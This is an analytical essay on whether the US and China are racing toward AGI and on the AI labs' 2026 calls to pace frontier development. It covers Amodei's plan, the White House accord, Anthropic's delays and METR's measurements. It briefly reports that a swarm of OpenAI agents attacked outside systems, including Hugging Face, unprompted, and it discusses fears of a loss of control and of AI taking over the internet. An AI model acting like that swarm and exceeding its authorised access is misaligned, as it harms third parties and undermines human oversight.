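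Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers who compete on efficiency, on getting people to use AI, and on putting it into machines. It attributes this to Beijing's priorities and to constraints on the industry, including a shortage of advanced chips. That shortage complicates Liu's case. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, told her that Chinese labs have too few chips and too little capital to bet everything on ever-larger models. A supporter of export controls could reply that China is not racing to AGI because the controls are working. If so, China's present restraint reflects its limited means, and Americans can infer little from it about what China would do with more chips.

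### The case that the rivalry is real

China can have reason to compete in AI without wanting AGI. The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* says that the Chinese government sees AI as a source of "comprehensive national power" and is quickly building it into surveillance, manufacturing and the armed forces. An American general who might have to fight over Taiwan has good reason to care about this, whatever Altman or Wang says. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a trillion-yuan investment announcement by the Bank of China and a report that China had told leading AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Such an instruction suggests that the Chinese government doesn't regard AI as an ordinary technology.

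Chinese labs have also stayed close behind American ones, with their best models trailing by some months. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) presents Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 as evidence that the company was quickly catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic. An American who believes in a decisive strategic advantage may find a competent follower nearly as worrying as a determined racer, because the follower could overtake if the leader stumbled.

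Whether China is following or racing affects what would happen if American labs slowed down. A follower learns from the leader's published methods and trains on its models' answers, so a Chinese lab that depended on American labs would have less to copy and would slow down too, at least for a while. A lab with its own chips, its own methods and the determination to reach AGI would pass them. American politicians who describe China as racing are therefore also predicting that it would not slow down if America did. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits a follower better, but China could decide to race if it got close enough.

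One speaker in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* says that people in both the United States and China see AI development as a race and organise their work around that idea. The speaker also thinks that Americans overuse the idea because it is simple, and that it does not drive most American policy.

### What American talk has done in China

The documents that Beijing published after the Action Plan contain little evidence that American statements had already pushed China into a race for AGI. The AI+ Initiative shows no sign of this, but officials had probably drafted much of it before July 2025, so it is a poor test. They had longer to revise the Five-Year Plan, but its phrase about exploring paths is weak evidence of a race for AGI.

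One American remark does seem to have changed Chinese policy. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, explained on television why the United States was letting Nvidia sell China a weaker chip, the H20. He said America was not selling China its best products and wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported the next month that some Chinese leaders found this insulting, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Beijing already wanted its companies to use Chinese chips and had raised concerns about the H20's security, so Lutnick may only have strengthened the case against the chip. His remark was also a boast about dominance in sales and had nothing to do with AGI or extinction.

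The clearest testimony about safety comes from Sacks, who was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025, just as the Action Plan came out. At a meeting, one Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening statement, that the United States was in a race for "global dominance", and said that it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Race framing could weaken caution abroad in this way, because anyone proposing a new rule has to explain why China should slow down when its rival has announced that it won't. But the evidence is one person's remark, which Sacks heard and passed on to Liu, and nobody has shown that any Chinese rule became weaker as a result. China brought in a law requiring labels on AI-generated content in September 2025.

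Warnings can cause suspicion too. In September 2026, as Americans argued about slowing AI down, Chinese experts told the state newspaper *Global Times* that both sides of the argument wanted to contain China. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reported their comments. The comments show how easily a listener can take a plea for restraint as a trick to preserve a lead, especially when some of the companies making the plea also want tighter export controls. They don't show what Chinese officials privately think, because both outlets belong to governments that like to blame America.

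Americans also treat Chinese caution about AI as a tactic. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes China's diplomacy on AI rules as an offensive. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion in 2026 with two Chinese scientists about cooperating on regulation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. China may well want rules that favour its own companies. But if each government dismisses the other's safety concerns as a tactic, neither can build the trust that an assurance game requires by stating those concerns.

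### The "dangerous fiction" thesis

Ó hÉigeartaigh draws the strongest conclusion from this history in a 2026 book chapter called *The most dangerous fiction*. He argues that the story of China racing America to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance is a fiction, "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does not deny that the two countries compete in trade, chips and weapons. *The three main doctrines* reproduces a similar argument, which adds that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

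The history of the labs supports that last point. OpenAI's founders feared Google, and those who left OpenAI to start rivals feared OpenAI. None of them needed China as a reason to start a lab, though several have since found it useful to cite China to policymakers in Washington.

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a US-China AI race a dangerous fiction because Americans who act on it could provoke the race they fear. Rendall and colleagues agree that China might feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. They suggest that some of its American promoters believe it, while others may be exaggerating deliberately, as groups with inside information and an interest in competition have done before. The Air Force's high estimates of Soviet missile numbers during the "missile gap" are one example.

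*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) had already reviewed academic and policy writing on a related idea and found numerous ways to challenge it. Most writers who disagree with Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that a broader kind of rivalry exists and don't answer him directly. The Atlantic Council's essay, for instance, describes a race over how societies will think, work and make decisions, rather than a race to obtain a single superweapon, and Ó hÉigeartaigh could accept nearly all of that.

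Three other objections to his thesis are stronger. First, the word "fiction" suggests that someone made the story up, but the American fear drew first on a published Chinese plan to lead the world and later on Chinese models that came close to America's best. Exaggeration would be a fairer charge. Second, his evidence about China's intentions is mostly public, and a government planning to race would have reasons not to announce it. Third, his thesis gets weaker with time. If American talk and export controls do push China towards AGI, as he fears, people who warned of a Chinese race will be able to say they were right, and nobody will be able to prove that they helped cause it.

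The resulting advice is less controversial than the label. Before a government gives up a safety measure because of China, it can ask what evidence it has that Chinese labs would use the time to get ahead. In May 2026 Trump cited America's lead as a reason for postponing a voluntary order, and the reports of his remarks contain no such evidence.

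## The 2026 calls by AI companies to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of four leading labs publicly agreed that AI was advancing too fast. Three of them had signed the 2023 extinction warning, but not that year's letter asking labs to pause. This time they discussed slowing their own work, to their own disadvantage, so their next actions are the best recent test of whether alarm leads rivals to slow down together.

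### From a staff letter to an essay

The calls began before September. In a June essay on regulation, Amodei wrote that he had long asked for modest measures, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, because they had seemed to be all that was possible. He changed his mind mainly because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview.

In late July, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the tools to be ready but did not ask anyone to use them yet. Amodei signed too, according to The Decoder. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement among AI's leaders that a slowdown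 might soon be necessary, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On September 9, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger backed him.

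Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on labs to improve their models more slowly, though not to halt training. Within 24 hours, the leaders of OpenAI, Google's AI lab and xAI had agreed with him (Martin, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). Altman replied that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He also promised to match Amodei's most concrete offer, to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

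Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Nvidia had more to lose than gain from a slowdown, since labs that train fewer models buy fewer chips.

### Amodei's plan and what limits it

Amodei proposed three steps, which he said need not happen in strict order:

1. Each leading lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever others did.
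2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Amodei begins the essay with his hopes for AI. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and could also bring abundance and a revival of democracy. He mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

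He then gave two reasons for fearing a loss of control. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack by OpenAI's agents, which had shown him what a more capable swarm might do. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

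He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He thinks researchers could learn enough from today's models to make the extra time worthwhile.

Amodei's third concern is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In his second essay, dated November 30, he gives this as one of his reasons for rejecting a pause, along with AI's benefits and his belief that safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible.

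Fear of authoritarian rivals limits the plan more than hope does. If a cure comes a year late, people die waiting, but it still comes. Someone who believes in a decisive strategic advantage may think that a lead lost for a year is lost for good. Amodei argues in the first essay that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. But in the second, according to Parekh, he estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. By these estimates, if Chinese labs carried on at full speed, the United States couldn't spend a year or two on safety and still be in front.

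American labs might be able to slow down without losing their lead over China. China might agree to slow down too, or its labs might slow down anyway because they learn so much from American ones. Export controls might also lengthen the lead. Amodei wants both the agreement and the controls, although the controls give China a reason to doubt that the agreement is about safety. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

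Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. Here Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead does conflict with his fear of losing control of AI.

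Other critics thought he wanted to slow down too much. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) rests its whole argument on the fear of a rival and says Trump's instinct that the winner of AI wins everything is right.

### Washington and Beijing

The plan's third step depended on Trump, who spent the week after the essay posting about the need to win. Parekh recalls that Washington called the slowdown a hoax. Yet Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese negotiators were already discussing AI during trade talks that month, and calls the discussions candid and constructive.

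After Xi Jinping visited the White House on September 24 and 25, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence". The Trump administration uses that term for all AI, so the dialogue isn't limited to machines far more capable than people. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese text uses "AI".

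Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The channel resembles the direct line Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI for an attack, but it does not slow AI development. On November 10 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that none of this included a commitment to slow AI development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert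 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Both governments had promised another round of the dialogue by the end of November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, a meeting Bessent had said would advance the dialogue, and their discussion may have been the only one. Neither Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) nor the Reuters report of Bessent's remarks after the meeting, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions a session of the dialogue or the incident channel.

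Bessent did announce an agreement that humans must always take part in major military decisions that use AI. This extends a 2024 promise by Joe Biden and Xi about the decision to use nuclear weapons. Since that promise came well before the alarm of 2026, the new agreement is weak evidence that the alarm had any effect. In the same interview, Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

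Xi sounded closer to Amodei's position than Trump did. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi, speaking in Shenzhen, called for the United States and China to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep it under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it. But Xi has little to lose by taking this position, because a slowdown at the frontier would hurt American companies more. China's labs are behind, and its main AI plan is about using the technology throughout the economy.

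Chinese commentators, including some outside *Global Times*, were more suspicious than Xi. A commentary from Fudan University discusses an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause that would bind leading labs in several countries. It acknowledges that such a pause would need both the United States and China, but also describes the proposal as partly long-term positioning by a company that had built a story around safety from the start.

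### A voluntary accord and a proposed compact

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. On December 3 the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

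This was a notable change for a president who had postponed a voluntary testing order in May to avoid hindering America's lead. It brought in Meta, whose leaders had not joined the 2023 warning, and Nvidia, whose head had rejected Amodei's call. Auditors could also make a later slowdown easier to check. But these deadlines concern how carefully companies work, and a company can meet them all while training its next model as fast as before.

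On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham made a broader proposal in a statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and asked countries to agree that humans must always keep control. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these is a limit on the speed of AI development. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, so British labs would not face new rules until other governments had agreed to the principles.

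### What the labs offered

By November Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, whereas nobody can punish Anthropic for ignoring its evaluators. Evaluators can still publish embarrassing findings if the company lets them. When the nonprofit METR assessed Anthropic's rate of progress in the autumn, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redactions protected both safety and Anthropic's lead, and outsiders could not tell how much they protected each.

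Amodei's second essay set out principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training or using a new frontier model, even internally. Government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training. Companies would also need embedded evaluators, and could not train or deploy models beyond set capability levels without matching gains in safety.

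His most novel principle is a "speed limit" on self-improvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait.

Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to require. During the wait, it may still use the new model for safety and security work. It also postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns by predicting text. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that it was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related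 work. According to Parekh, they include some of its most senior capability researchers, and Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) adds that the company delayed some product launches.

Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. He also says that six weeks is a long time when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That probably explains the gap between 14 days and 90. He is behaving like a player in an assurance game who doesn't yet trust the others, since a lab that waited 90 days could lose its whole lead unless its rivals waited too.

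Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly small. If six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control, he reasons, a 14-day wait after each would give humanity 84 more days. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do, and he supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Amodei would answer that the race would continue under less careful leaders. The strength of that answer depends on whether stopping would persuade anyone, and no leading lab has tried it.

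On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This goes further than Altman's position in 2015, when he doubted that anyone could stop AI.

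OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested defining the limits by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next in a text. A score of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower scores are better. Perplexity is appealing because a lab can calculate it with little compute for any model, however capable, whereas models soon get nearly everything right on most tests.

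Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which the limit wouldn't cover. The last objection is the most serious. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks. This can make it a much better programmer or hacker without making it better at predicting text, so if two models had equal perplexity, one could still be much more dangerous than the other.

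The disagreement is friendly, but it is about how to tell where the danger begins. The labs have not yet agreed on how to measure the danger, let alone on a threshold. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, uncertainty about the threshold made cooperation collapse.

### Whether development slowed

| Step | Who decided | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, summer | Anthropic, to comply with US export controls | Use of two finished models, for several weeks |
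| Delay of OpenAI's share listing, September | OpenAI | A sale of shares |
| Later start to pretraining, November | Anthropic | Its next frontier model, for at least six weeks |
| Waiting period for new models, November | Anthropic | Use of a new model in capabilities research, for 14 days |
| Pause in general releases, November | Anthropic | Public access to new frontier models |

Only the later start to pretraining and the waiting period directly slow the growth of capabilities, and both are Anthropic's. The suspension in the first row came before the September calls. Fortune (2026) describes it as part of two months in which the administration restricted and selectively released advanced models with few rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that fears about hacking had twice forced the government to improvise regulation that summer. The government had already taken a leading lab's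 models out of use because of what they could do to computer systems, even though it publicly rejected slowing down.

On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and about a week later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model. Anthropic's pause in general releases began three weeks after it released the model that one independent tester, Artificial Analysis, ranked as the best available. The pause will hurt the company more if a rival releases a better model before the pause ends.

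METR's measurements show AI progress getting faster. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. On November 20, METR reported that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, was doubling about every 3.6 months. It also calculated from OpenAI's data that errors in predicting text had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before.

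Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On November 10, the company told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

These figures show that the delays are small. At METR's rate of doubling, six weeks of progress lengthens the tasks AI can do by about 30%, and 14 days by about 9%. If a lab had sped up as much as Anthropic has but lost six weeks in every half-year, it would still be improving its models about one and a half times as fast as Anthropic was before the recent acceleration. Six weeks is also less than an eighth of the shorter period Amodei hoped to gain. The figures don't prove that the September calls failed, because labs planned and trained most of the autumn's models before the calls, and a training run that starts in January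 instead of November can affect the figures only in 2027.

Anthropic also continued some of its capabilities research while it waited. The loss of progress is probably smaller than these figures, unless the company extends the delay, which Amodei says is possible.

### Investors, antitrust law and self-interest

Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars when their leaders called for a slowdown. AI stocks fell the following week. Martin thinks this gave the companies a strong incentive not to slow down. He adds that a real slowdown could affect the whole American economy, since AI spending might reach 2.5% of GDP the next year.

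Altman said that weekend that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing, while Anthropic went ahead with its own. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's worry may be genuine but points out that his company was winning the race and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf concludes that Amodei's conscience and his financial interest can't be aligned, so someone else should decide the pace. He also welcomes Amodei's admission that commercial incentives make the dangers worse.

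Trent (2026) is harsher in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. He calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and thinks slowing the frontier would protect the companies already there. A shared limit on the pace of development would help preserve the companies' ranking, and Anthropic was in first place. The November announcement may also have had a political motive. In *Anthropic将下一代AI模型预训练推迟至明年1月*, the business reporter 樊 (2026) places it in the context of the Democrats' victory in the congressional elections, which made regulation more likely and gave companies a reason to help write it.

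Some details of Amodei's proposal fit this explanation badly, because a company that mainly wanted protection would have asked for the opposite. The law would cover only companies near the frontier, so smaller competitors would be exempt. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low, strongly agrees with him on both points.

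Investors reacted differently to the second essay than to the first. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, but they rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the company announced its delay. The rise may have had other causes, but if investors were responding to the essay, they may have liked the caution or noticed how little it would cost.

The second step of Amodei's plan poses a problem under American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce because such agreements usually raise prices. A pact to train models more slowly could look like a cartel even if everyone in it feared extinction. Amodei concedes that some useful coordination would need government support. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse" and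 propose another way to structure safety talks until the federal government shows real leadership.

AI Impacts, a research group, asks why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei couldn't get the cooperation needed for a joint pause, and work out how to police it, if they wanted one. All four say the danger is huge and imminent, and they have more power to arrange a pause than almost anyone else. The law and China are part of the answer. But the law didn't stop any of the four from delaying a training run by six weeks on his own, and the labs didn't need an exemption to ask the government openly for a common rule. Amodei has now asked for one. The others' agreement would mean more if they supported a rule as specific as his 60 to 90 days.

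### The warnings and the incident

Amodei attributed his change of mind more to events than to speeches, citing faster progress and the attack by OpenAI's agents. The comparison with 2023 supports him, since very similar warnings that year led no lab to pause. By 2026 there had been an incident, and the models were powerful enough to do serious harm. Many other things had changed too. For example, Anthropic had become wealthier and taken the lead, which made a delay easier for it to accept.

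The movement toward a slowdown began before Coxon's warning. The staff letter came six weeks earlier, and OpenAI had been discussing the subject internally. The warning may have affected the timing, since METR and Redwood Research had published their investigation of the incident in August, but Amodei waited until a former employee's post had made the danger a national subject. Martin attributes the shift in public opinion to the incident, evidence that people were trying to misuse AI for weapons research, and the growing number of warnings from scientists.

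The essay itself probably added to what the labs knew about their rivals. Each lab head may have privately favored a slower pace without knowing whether the others did. After Amodei spoke and three competitors publicly agreed, each had some reason to expect restraint from the rest. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a change in expectations can sometimes be enough to move firms from racing to pacing. The autumn's agreement changed what the labs said they wanted, but it gave them little ability to see whether a rival had started its next training run.

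The warnings' effect on Washington is harder to separate from other pressures. Trump signed the accord five weeks before congressional elections. His officials had already worried about hacking that summer, and he never accepted that AI might threaten humanity. He could support auditors and an incident channel for the sake of security or votes. That made agreement easier to reach, but it also meant he had no reason of his own to want AI to advance more slowly.
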